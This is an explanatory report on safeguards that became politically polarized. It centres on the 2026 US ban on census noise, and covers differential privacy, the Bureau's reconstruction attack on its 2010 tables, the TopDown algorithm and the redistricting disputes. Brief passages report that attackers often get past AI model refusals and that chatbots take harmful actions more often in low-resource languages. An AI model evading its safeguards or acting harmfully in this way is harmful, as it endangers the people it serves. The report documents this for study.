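# When technical safeguards become politically polarized and then get banned

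## What is a technical safeguard, and when is it polarized or banned?

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), that bars two of its statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from adding noise, or random changes, to the figures they publish. The Census Bureau had relied on noise to stop outsiders from working out individual people's answers from its published tables.

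Noise of this kind is a technical safeguard, a method that designers build into a system to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes seventeen kinds of safeguards for AI systems, from filtering dangerous material out of training data to running AI agents in sandboxes that keep them from acting directly on the outside world. Most of these work out of public view. Four safeguards that attracted controversy in the United States are census noise, content moderation classifiers, watermarks on AI output, and refusals by AI models.

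The Census Bureau adds noise to its statistics because federal law forbids it to reveal what any particular person reported, and a detailed table can do that without printing a name. A table that shows one man over 80 on a city block, for example, describes that man. Methods that deal with this problem are called disclosure avoidance. For the detailed results of the 2020 Census, the Bureau used noise based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

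A content moderation classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a post is to break a platform's rules. Platforms use classifiers because their users upload far more than human moderators could read. When a post scores above a threshold, the platform removes it, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a moderator.

A watermark is a signal that an AI developer places in text, images, sound or video to show where the material came from. People usually cannot see or hear it, but the right software can detect it. People can forge watermarks, or remove them by altering the content, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

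A refusal happens when a model declines a request because its developer trained it to, or when a separate filter stops the exchange. Developers use refusals to withhold help with weapons or crime, for example, but attackers can sometimes get around them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards on AI models about half the time if they had ten attempts.

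All four cases were chosen because they became controversial. They can show how a dispute over a safeguard unfolds, but not how often safeguards end up in one, because the sample leaves out uncontroversial safeguards. A feature that all four share may be just as common among safeguards that nobody has fought over. The Census Bureau's history supplies some of the missing cases. A post on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog dates the use of swapping (exchanging some households' records between places) to the 1990 census and the use of another kind of noise in workforce statistics to 2002. The Bureau built differential privacy into a public mapping tool in 2008, according to its *Protecting The Statistics* (2018). None of these steps set off anything like the later fight. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the ban unprecedented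 as far as its authors know, and one event is not enough to estimate how often safeguards are banned.

### Goal, method and setting

People who argue about a safeguard may be arguing about its goal, its method or its setting, and in political fights they tend not to distinguish between these.

The goal of census noise is confidentiality. The 2026 order left that duty in place because, by its own terms, it does not apply where it would conflict with a statute. The method is to add noise. An agency could instead coarsen a table, by rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges, or suppress a figure by leaving it out. The setting is the amount of noise, which in differential privacy is fixed by a number called epsilon (ε). According to the Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), an epsilon of zero means perfect privacy and low accuracy, and an infinite epsilon means perfect accuracy and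 low privacy.

In the basic definition of epsilon, if two versions of the census records differ only in one person's data, the probability of any given publication under one version may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, where e is about 2.718. In April 2021 the Bureau published test data with an epsilon of 12.2. After users complained about accuracy, it announced in June that it would use 19.61 for the real redistricting data (Census Bureau, 2021). Because epsilon is an exponent, this increase of 7.41 loosened the limit by a factor of roughly 1,650. That factor describes a worst case and does not predict how often a real attacker would succeed, but it shows how far the Bureau could move towards its critics without giving up the method.

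The Data Foundation, a nonpartisan organization in Washington that takes no position on whether the order should stand, divides such choices between policymakers and statisticians in *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Accountable policymakers should decide how much accuracy the public gives up for how much protection, because that is a question of values, and statisticians should handle the technical question of which method reaches a given level of protection with the least damage to the data. The census case does not fit this division well. A committee "comprised solely of senior career executives" chose epsilon, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, so civil servants made the value judgment, although they consulted data users at length. Five years later a political department settled the choice of method.

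The Data Foundation nevertheless reads the order as a legitimate policy decision about how much alteration of published figures is acceptable. That reading makes sense if the objection is to any alteration at all. Someone may reasonably think that a government should never publish a number it has deliberately changed, even slightly, and no finite epsilon would satisfy that person. If the complaint is that the figures were too inaccurate, a ban is harder to justify, because the Bureau could have raised epsilon again or exempted more tables. The Commerce Department's public defense mixed these two objections. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story, a department spokesperson blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for lost confidence in the statistics. "Indiscriminate" is a complaint about how widely and heavily an agency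 applies noise, but the order forbids any noise. NPR asked for examples of such use and got no reply.

The same three layers exist in the other cases, although private companies control most of the settings.

| Safeguard | Goal | Method | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census noise | Confidentiality of individual answers | Random changes to data or published figures | Epsilon, and the choice of tables that receive noise |
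| Moderation classifier | Fewer posts that break a platform's rules | A model that scores posts | The threshold for action |
| Watermark | Knowledge of which content came from AI | A detectable signal in the output | The strength of the signal, and the certainty a detector needs before it reports a match |
| Refusal | Less help from AI models for people who intend harm | Training, or a filter around the model | The range of requests that count as too dangerous |

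### The price of protection

Each of these settings involves a tradeoff. More noise protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate. A lower threshold catches more forbidden posts but also removes more innocent ones. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but may alter the output more. Refusals involve a tradeoff too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. A model that always refuses such questions fails students and public health officials, while one that always answers will sometimes help an attacker. Somebody has to decide how many failures of each kind to accept, and that decision can become political even when the engineering is sound.

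Safeguards may also disadvantage some people more than others. When the Census Bureau tested its noise on 2010 data, users reported that the accuracy of population counts differed between large and small places, and between racially diverse and homogeneous areas. The Bureau adjusted the system in response and conceded that it could not satisfy everyone. Refusals also protect people unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South. Watermarks probably have a less obvious version of this problem, because people who want to deceive have a reason to remove them, which leaves them mostly in the work of people who had nothing to hide.

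Coarsening and suppression have an advantage over noise because every published figure is true, if less detailed. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters of the order also consider them more transparent and easier to understand. But like noise, these methods do the most harm to data on small areas and small population groups. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that they can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for these areas and groups. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that some counties have only a couple of hundred residents and might drop out of the published data. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, a firm opponent of the ban, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more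 useful than the other options that stopped a newly discovered attack. If Desfontaines is right, users of small-area data will lose more under the permitted methods than they lost to noise, or the published tables will be less safe.

### Politicized, polarized, banned

A safeguard is politicized when it becomes a subject of open political dispute, and polarized when support and opposition follow party lines. The two often happen together, but either can increase without the other.

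*Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) measured politicization and polarization separately in 6,985 newspaper and television stories from the first months of the pandemic. Its measure of politicization was how often a story mentioned politicians, and its measure of polarization was how far the language around Republicans differed from the language around Democrats. Newspapers scored high on both. Network television gave politicians no more prominence than scientists, but its language was about as polarized as the newspapers'. Hart, Chinn and Soroka note that coverage of politicians uniting against a threat would also count as politicized, so their definition is broader than the one above, which requires a dispute.

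*The nature and origins of political polarization over science* (Rekker, 2021) distinguishes divergence, where opinions are far apart, from alignment, where a person's party or ideology predicts their opinion. Only alignment counts as polarization in this report. If half of all demographers detested census noise but the critics were spread evenly between the parties, the method would have a serious problem with its users, but it would not be polarized.

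Rekker also warns against treating every partisan dispute that involves science as a rejection of science. When parties argue over whether governments should cut spending in a recession, both sides cite economists, and there is no consensus for either to reject. Disputes over safeguards are often more like that than like disputes over whether humans cause climate change. Research can show whether swapping leaves people's records exposed, but facts alone can't settle whether a town should accept a slightly wrong population count to keep its residents anonymous. A party can oppose that tradeoff without denying any finding.

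A ban is a binding prohibition on using a safeguard. The 2026 order is a ban: "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." It is binding even though a later administration could revoke it. Banning a method leaves its goal in place, so the Census Bureau still has to protect the same people with fewer tools.

### How a safeguard can end

A ban is the most visible way to end a safeguard, and census noise is the clear example among the four cases. Governments and owners can also end safeguards in less visible ways.

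A government can refuse to buy a product unless its developer leaves out or changes a safeguard. In 2025 the White House told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. This gave developers a commercial reason to reconsider which requests their models refuse, but it was not a ban, because they could still sell models that didn't meet the standards to other customers.

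Legal threats work by creating costs and uncertainty, and a suit that fails in court can still keep a dispute alive. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the Census Bureau's new privacy protections before the 2020 redistricting data came out. The case ended without stopping the release, and states drew their voting maps from the noisy figures. Michigan Public reports that in 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued over differential privacy to try to force new census results. The Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. A three-judge court found that the suit had come too late, and the group refiled, continuing to challenge a different statistical technique.

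Losing funding can weaken a safeguard that remains legal, because people must be paid to run it. Cuts to the federal workforce reduced the Census Bureau's expertise shortly before the order. The cuts are an imperfect example, since nothing suggests they were aimed at noise, but they left fewer specialists to design whatever replaces it.

An owner can also withdraw a safeguard when no law requires it to. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated moderation would focus on illegal content and severe violations and stop searching proactively for lesser ones. Meta made the change shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, after years of Republican complaints about its moderation, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed its mind or conceded to political pressure.

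## Why did the Census Bureau add noise to the 2020 results, and how?

The Census Bureau added noise to the 2020 results because of a legal duty dating from 1954, when Congress enacted Title 13 of the US Code. Section 9 forbids the Bureau to make "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census* (boyd, 2019) explains that Bureau employees swear to keep responses confidential for life and risk fines and prison if they don't. Police, immigration services and courts cannot obtain anyone's answers, and the National Archives releases the original records only after 72 years. Practice was looser during the Second World War, when officials used data from the 1940 census to help locate Japanese Americans.

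Title 13 requires the Census Bureau to keep responses confidential but lets it choose the method. For the 1970 and 1980 censuses, the Bureau withheld certain tables about small areas, according to *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, a guide from the population research organization PRB. From 1990 to 2010, it relied mainly on swapping. It exchanged the locations of households that differed from their neighbors with those of similar households elsewhere, so nobody could be sure that an unusual record in a table belonged to a household that actually lived there. In the 2010 data, for example, the Bureau swapped a white couple who lived on Liberty Island, New York, with an Asian household.

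Swapping is also a kind of noise, and the Census Bureau described it that way when it announced the 2020 settings. But the Bureau kept the details of its swapping secret, because they would have helped outsiders undo the protection. Because users of the data couldn't work out how much swapping had distorted their figures, few people complained about it.

In 2010, the Bureau assumed that adding people together in tables made them safe, a weakness that had little to do with the amount of swapping. When it released individual records without names, it included only a 10 percent sample and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. For tables, it required no protection beyond swapping, even for census blocks, the smallest unit of census geography, which can contain a single resident. It published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly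 500 per person.

### How a reconstruction attack works

A reconstruction attack starts from published tables and works back to the individual records behind them. It is possible because every published count rules out some combinations of records, and enough counts together may rule out all combinations but one. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, demonstrate this on a block in Jefferson County, Alabama:

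1. One table gives the block's population as 16, so the attacker starts with 16 blank records.
2. Tables of sex by age fill in the sex and age group on every record. They show one man aged 67 to 69, for example, and three women aged 55 to 59.
3. Tables of race and ethnicity show four White residents, twelve Black residents and no Hispanic residents.
4. A table of White residents by sex and age shows one man aged 67 to 69, one woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Those are the four White residents, so the other twelve records belong to Black residents.

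The attacker now has a complete list of the block's residents by sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The Bureau never published such a list, and its rules prohibited one.

The list has no names, so the attacker needs another source, such as a marketing database of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. If the database shows only one man in his late sixties on that block, he must be the man on the list, and the attacker can add his race to the database. This last step is called reidentification.

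In larger blocks the puzzle is too big to solve by hand, but the principle is the same. Each published count is an equation whose unknowns are the numbers of people of each type, and those numbers must be whole and non-negative. Commercial optimization software can solve such systems and check whether another solution fits the same tables. If none does, the attacker knows, without seeing any confidential data, that the reconstruction is exact.

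### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

The Bureau decided in 2017 that its earlier methods would not be enough for 2020, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). Its main evidence came from an attack its researchers carried out on the 2010 tables. They used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables and tried to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

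In the final version of the study, exactly one solution fitted the tables in 70 percent of inhabited blocks. Those blocks held only 97 million people, or 31 percent of the population, because small blocks are easier to solve. An earlier version, which used 32 sets of tables, found exact solutions for 65 percent of blocks, covering 83 million people. The number of possible solutions matters because Muralidhar (2022) had objected, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible.

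"Exact" here means identical to the file after swapping, with ages grouped. To see how much protection swapping had added, the researchers compared their reconstruction with the original responses. Nationwide, 92 percent of the reconstructed records matched an original record when ages were grouped, and 47 percent did when the exact age in years had to match.

The researchers then tried to attach names, as an attacker would, using two different files. One combined data from four commercial providers. The other was a best case for the attacker, with location, sex and age taken from the census itself. The blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that an early version of the best-case attack made 238 million matches, about 180 million of them correct, or 58 percent of the population. The final version made 268 million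 matches, 209 million of them correct, or about 68 percent of the population. With the commercial file, the attacker got 68 million right, or 22 percent.

These totals overstate how much the tables revealed. Lincoln County, West Virginia, was 96.7 percent White in 2020, so anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right, even if that resident never filled in a census form. The guess is based on the county's makeup rather than the resident's own answers. In the commercial test, an attacker who assumed that everybody belonged to the most common group on their block would have been right 46 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the reconstruction.

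A better test is how well the attack works on people for whom such guesses fail. Abowd and colleagues therefore singled out people in exactly solved blocks who were the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most neighbors. The best-case attacker matched 2.4 million of these people and was right about 95 percent of the time. With the commercial file, the attacker was just as accurate but correctly identified only 560,000 of them, about one American in 550. That breach is much smaller than the headline totals, but still serious for an agency whose legal duty covers every individual. A determined attacker could probably do more, since the attack did not use most of the published tables. Some of the unused tables covered matters that people may guard more closely than race, such as whether a child was adopted or a couple was of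 the same sex.

The researchers also tested whether swapping more households would fix the problem. They applied different protections to the 2010 data and repeated the attack on the same vulnerable group.

| Protection or guess | Correct inferences, commercial file | Correct inferences, best-case file |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Experimental swapping of 5% of homes | 98.2% | 97.4% |
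| Experimental swapping of 50% of homes | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| The 2020 noise system | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| Guesses in proportion to the block's racial makeup | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Even with half of all homes swapped, the attacker was right about three times in four. With the 2020 system, the attacker did hardly better than someone guessing from the makeup of the block. The comparison somewhat understates how well swapping can protect people, because the experimental versions did not concentrate on small blocks as the 2010 version had. Most of the study's researchers also work or have worked for the Bureau, so they were judging their own agency's choice. The result covers only one kind of attack, and an early draft, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), acknowledges that the 2020 system may be vulnerable to undiscovered attacks.

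The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* reports that a working group later compared ten methods of protecting block populations in the 2030 census and preferred mathematically calibrated noise, as the Bureau had for 2020. The 2026 order superseded that plan.

### What differential privacy promises

The Lincoln County example contains the main idea of differential privacy. A publication exposes a person only so far as it depends on that person's own record, so a protective method should produce nearly the same results whatever that record contains. In symbols, a method M satisfies differential privacy if

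Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

D is the full set of confidential records. D′ is the same set with one person's record removed or changed. M is the whole procedure that turns records into published figures, including its random noise. S is any set of possible results, such as "the published population of this block is 12 or more". Pr is the probability, over the random noise, that the result falls in S. The factor e^ε is the limit that epsilon sets. The inequality must hold for every S and for every pair D and D′ that differ in one person. Because D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality limits the difference in both directions.

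Suppose an attacker believes there is a 50 percent chance that a certain person lives on a block. If ε is 1, no published result can raise that estimate above 73 percent. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 52 percent. These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has.

A method without randomness can't meet this condition unless it publishes the same thing whatever the data, so a ban on noise also rules out differential privacy. For example, a rounded figure might change if one record changed. The old figure would then have a probability of 1 with one version of the data and 0 with the other, which no finite epsilon allows.

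Two other properties of the method appealed to the Bureau. The privacy losses from separate publications add up predictably, so an agency can set a total "privacy-loss budget" and divide it among its tables. Once the noise has been added, no later processing can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the confidential data again. The Bureau could also publish its code and settings, which it could not safely do with swapping.

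### A worked example

Take a block with 10 residents and an epsilon of 1. If one resident's record were missing, the count would be 9, so one person changes the count by 1. A standard way to protect a count like this is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of a noise value x is

(1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b), where b = 1/ε

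Here b is 1, so the density of publishing a number y is proportional to e^(−|y−10|) if the resident is in the data and to e^(−|y−9|) if not. The distances from y to 10 and from y to 9 differ by at most 1, so neither density is more than e times the other, which is the limit that an epsilon of 1 requires.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2 · b, or about 1.4 people. For a block of 10 people, that is an error of about 14 percent, which makes the figure nearly useless by itself.

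Combining 100 such blocks gives a population of 1,000. Each block's noise is independent and has a variance of 2, so the variance of the sum is 200 and its standard deviation is about 14 people, or 1.4 percent of the population. The error is only 10 times larger than for a single block, even though the population is 100 times larger, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Noise can therefore hide individuals on a block and still leave good figures for a town.

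### The TopDown Algorithm

Adding noise to every block and summing the results would have been simple, but larger areas would have had larger errors. In *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) calculate that if each of the 5.9 million blocks that could have residents received noise with a variance of 1, the national total would have a standard deviation of about 2,400 people. If the Bureau instead split the same privacy budget equally among six levels of geography and measured each level separately, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 people at every level. Block counts would be somewhat less accurate, but counts for almost all larger areas would be far more accurate.

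The 2020 system, called the TopDown Algorithm, follows the second approach. It first adds noise to counts of people by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence, separately and in combination. It does this at all six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (roughly neighborhoods), block groups and blocks.

After noise is added, a state's county counts may not add up to the state's count, and some counts are negative or imply impossible combinations. The second phase corrects these problems from the top down. The software finds the national table closest to the national measurements, giving more weight to the more precise measurements and allowing no negative numbers. It rounds this table to whole people and keeps it fixed. It then does the same for the states, whose tables must add up to the national one, and continues down to the blocks. The final product is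 an artificial list of people and homes. The Bureau's ordinary software produces all the published tables from this list, so their figures always agree.

The Bureau published a few figures without noise. It released exact total populations for the states, which determine seats in Congress, and for the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It also released the exact number of housing units on each block, and the exact number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes. Local governments already use these address counts to help the Bureau correct its address list. The Bureau did add noise to the number of people living at the addresses.

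The Bureau chose its settings by testing the system on 2010 data, because tuning it on the 2020 responses would have leaked information about them. The main accuracy target, set for redistricting, was that in at least 95 percent of areas with 500 or more people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of the enumerated share. Early test releases had an epsilon of 4.0 for data on people. After more than 600 experimental runs, the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced an epsilon of 10.3, and the final redistricting file had 17.14. Housing data had another 2.47, for a total of 19.61.

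The increase did not make every figure less private. The table shows each level's share of the budget for data on people, and the average error in total population when the Bureau ran the final settings on 2010 data.

| Level | Share in April 2021 test | Final share | Average error (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% | 0 |
| State | 15% | 35% | 0 |
| County | 8% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Tract | 5% | 17% | 1.9 |
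| Block group | 17% | 31% | 16.0 |
| Block | 51% | 4% | 4.9 |

The total budget more than doubled, but the amount assigned directly to blocks fell by about four-fifths, which made it harder to tell which block a person lived on. Most of the state-level share went toward accurate counts of tribal areas, which the system treated as separate branches within their states. Counts for official block groups were poor because the system instead measured specially drawn groups of blocks, which followed the boundaries of towns and other local governments more closely.

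The final epsilon, 19.61, is hard to interpret. By the formula, it allows one result to be about 330 million times as probable with one version of a person's record as with another. That is a very weak limit, but only extremely unlikely noise could produce a ratio that large. The Bureau's noise follows a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, and for this kind of noise it measured privacy loss in a different unit, rho (ρ), which also limits the average case. The redistricting file had a rho of 2.63, which corresponds to an average factor of at most about 14, excluding the figures published exactly. To state an epsilon for this noise, the Bureau had to allow a one-in-ten-billion exception to the formula. The repeated attack on the 2010 data is therefore better evidence of practical protection than epsilon is, although that test used the settings for a more detailed file that the Bureau released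 in 2023.

### Why the adjustment causes systematic error

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, and it averages zero over many counts. But the second phase, mainly through its rule against negative numbers, introduces a systematic error into the published figures. Sparsely populated blocks tend to gain people, and crowded ones tend to lose them.

With the Laplace noise from the earlier example, a count whose true value is zero comes out positive half the time and negative half the time. If the Bureau replaced every negative result with zero, only the positive errors would remain, and the count would be half a person too high on average. The redistricting file has 2,016 combinations of characteristics for each block, nearly all of them empty, so these errors would add about 1,000 nonexistent residents to a block.

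The TopDown Algorithm avoids anything so extreme, because it adjusts all the counts together and makes them fit the total for the larger area. But because that total is fixed, any people added to empty categories and empty blocks must be taken from populated ones. In the run on 2010 data, blocks with no residents gained 2.7 people on average. The median error was plus 1 for blocks with 1 to 9 residents, minus 5 for those with 100 to 999, and minus 26 for those with 1,000 or more. The least racially diverse two-fifths of blocks gained about 1.6 people each on average, while the most diverse fifth lost about 1.7.

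More noise makes the bias worse, since it leaves more negative numbers to remove. But the Bureau could have avoided the bias and still used differential privacy by publishing the noisy measurements as they were, including some negative populations. It chose not to because its software for making tables needed a list of whole people, and because a report of minus 1.3 residents would have looked strange. Abowd and colleagues note in the TopDown paper that any method that can turn a zero into a positive number but never into a negative one has a systematic bias, including swapping, an older method.

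The Bureau reduced the error by making the adjustment in stages. At most levels, the software set total populations first, then filled in race, age and the other details, so the many empty categories no longer distorted the totals. For the most diverse fifth of tracts, this cut the average loss from 0.26 people to 0.04. The change did not help blocks, where the software still adjusted everything in a single step.

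## Were the technical objections to the noise sound?

Some of the objections were sound, and the Census Bureau changed its settings because of them. Others relied on a flawed comparison or on early test data that the Bureau later replaced. Critics argued that the Bureau had exaggerated the threat, that noise would distort voting maps, that small places would get absurd figures, and that the law had never required so much protection.

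### How much of the attack was luck?

An early version of the Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables produced records that matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity 46.48 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never calculated how many matches to expect by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex appeared on a block 52.6 percent of the time. Guessing that everyone belongs to the most common racial and ethnic group on their block is right 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's result.

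Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) defended the Bureau in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, arguing that Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation counts matches wrongly. Suppose a block has 100 residents, one of them a 50-year-old woman, and an attacker guesses "50-year-old woman" 100 times. The Bureau would count one match, because it paired each guess with a different resident. Ruggles and Van Riper would count 100. By their method, an attacker who always made this guess would be right about 57 percent of the time, although such women were less than 1 percent of the population. The simulation measures how often a block contains a certain kind of person rather than how well an attacker can list its residents.

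The reply is correct, but Ruggles and Van Riper were still right that the Bureau's headline figures meant little without a baseline. In the later test with commercial data, simple guessing did better overall than the reconstruction.

Luck poorly explains the results on small blocks and for unusual people. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6 percent of the time, while the reconstruction matched on all the characteristics just over 20 percent of the time. Jessica Hullman made this gap a central point against the luck argument in *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy*. Ordinary statistical guesses also always fail for people outside a block's most common group, where the attack had its clearest advantage. This weakens the argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification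 Attack* (Francis 2022) that the attack reveals little beyond such guesses.

Ruggles and Van Riper explained the 20 percent by pointing out that the published tables already gave each small block's residents by sex, race and five-year age group with near-perfect accuracy, and that a guess at someone's exact age within a five-year group is right about one time in five. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) similarly argues that for over 90 percent of the population, reconstruction is little more than looking up a set of tables. The two sides therefore largely agree about what an attacker could reconstruct, but the critics considered this an old and harmless feature of census tables, while the Bureau concluded that the tables had been exposing records that its own rules protected.

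The critics' best evidence that the feature was harmless is the lack of known victims. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues respond that successful attackers have little reason to announce themselves, and that the Bureau generally does not confirm suspected breaches. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but the Bureau has no public example of harm.

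Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would go to such trouble to learn facts like age and race, which are often available from voter registration records. That is reasonable for most people, though less so for a family that keeps its mixed-race background private. The census also holds more sensitive information about how members of a household are related, but *Escalation of Commitment* points out that the Bureau never published a reconstruction that included it. The tables constrain relationships less tightly than race, so many different reconstructions might fit them. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) raised similar doubts about another method of reconstructing census records, finding that the rare records this method produced almost never existed in the real data.

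### Did noise distort voting maps?

States use census counts to draw districts of nearly equal population. Courts also use them in Voting Rights Act cases, where plaintiffs usually have to show that a minority group could form a majority in a district. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested both uses with the Bureau's April 2021 demonstration data, which applied the new noise to 2010 census results in two versions, with epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5. They compared these data with the published 2010 figures. Swapping had left each block's total population unchanged in the published figures, so the comparison shows the exact error in the demonstration data's block totals.

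At an epsilon of 12.2, the average precinct's population changed by 18 people, or about 1 percent. Racially mixed precincts and moderately Democratic precincts tended to lose people, while more racially uniform ones tended to gain them. These biases were typically 5 to 15 people per precinct, but they could add up where similar precincts were close together. The average congressional district in the states studied changed by 308 people, while two districts in and around Philadelphia changed by an average of 2,151.

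The team then used the noisy data to simulate 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts, allowing no district to differ from the average population by more than 0.1 percent. By the original counts, 9,915 of these maps broke that limit. In East Ramapo, New York, where a court had found that school board elections violated the Voting Rights Act, the team combined census data with voters' names to estimate their race. In 6,774 simulated plans, two districts had a Black and Hispanic majority according to the original data. With the noisy data, 56 percent of those plans appeared to have only one.

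The Bureau raised epsilon to 19.61 and revised the adjustment it made after adding noise, partly in response to an earlier draft of the study by Kenny and colleagues. When the team repeated its work with the final settings, the largest error in a congressional district's population fell from 2,164 people to 319, and the bias against mixed precincts fell by about half. Raising epsilon further would probably not have removed the remaining bias, because the Bureau had tuned its system for units such as tracts, whose boundaries often differ from those of precincts. Some simulated districts still differed by several percentage points in their partisan or racial makeup, depending on which data the team used.

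Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) were more reassuring in *Census TopDown*. They ran the Bureau's algorithm, and a simpler version of their own, on reconstructed 2010 records for Texas. They concluded that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerable population balance and that lawyers could still detect racially polarized voting. Analysts often detect it by plotting each precinct's support for a candidate against its racial makeup and fitting a line. Noise made the line flatter, which hid some of the polarization, mainly because the usual method gives a precinct with a handful of voters as much weight as one with thousands. When the researchers left out tiny precincts, or weighted precincts by votes cast, the problem almost disappeared.

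The results differ partly because the studies tested different things. Cohen and colleagues used an older version of the algorithm and focused on one county, while Kenny and colleagues used the Bureau's own test release and covered several states and types of election. Kenny and colleagues also assumed people would use the data exactly as published, as they had in the past, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed for simple corrections.

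They also disagreed about what counts as harm. Most states make their congressional districts equal in population to within one person. After the 2010 census, every district in Alabama had either 682,819 or 682,820 residents. Kenny and colleagues treated strict equality as the standard courts apply, since the Supreme Court has required states to justify even tiny differences. Cohen and colleagues saw the one-person limit as a habit that neither the law nor the accuracy of the census had ever justified. Noise does make such precision impossible to verify, but ordinary counting errors had already made it largely illusory.

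State legislative districts usually have more leeway. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, analyzed millions of simulated legislative maps and found that legal limits can amplify the effect of noise. If districts may differ in population by up to 10 percent, for example, a small error can move a map from 9.99 percent to 10.01 and make it appear unlawful. Mapmakers can usually avoid this by staying well inside the limit. They concluded that, at least for state legislatures, Alabama's claim that differential privacy prevented fair maps "lacks support".

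Five of the six researchers behind the critical 2021 study later reached a milder conclusion. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), Kenny, McCartan and colleagues estimated that the 2020 system was about as accurate as swapping, and that the errors from both were generally no larger than those from missed residents and unanswered questions. However, both methods could cause large errors in places with few people. The team also found that the noisy measurements from before the adjustment, which the Bureau had at first refused to release, were unbiased. Publishing them in place of the adjusted figures would have avoided the bias from the adjustment, but they were too noisy to use without further statistical modeling, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people.

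### Port Royal and Stony Creek

In November 2025 Trey Mayfield, a former counsel to the Census Bureau's director, told a House subcommittee that a test on 2010 data had raised the population count of Port Royal, Virginia, by 87 percent and cut that of Stony Creek by 43 percent (Mayfield 2025, *Congressional Testimony of Trey Mayfield*).

Both percentages appear in *How Differential Privacy Harms Census Data in Virginia*, a handout from the Cooper Center, a research center at the University of Virginia. They are genuine, but they come from the Bureau's first demonstration data, released in October 2019. That release used an epsilon of 4 for data on people, well below the final values, and 2 for housing, somewhat below the final values. The Bureau later also switched to a kind of noise that produced fewer extreme errors, and changed its geographic units to follow town boundaries more closely.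 Mayfield said that the figures came from a test, but did not mention how much the system had changed, and went on to call all the 2020 population data below the state level "false". The examples show what an early version did to two towns in 2010 data, not errors in the towns' published 2020 populations.

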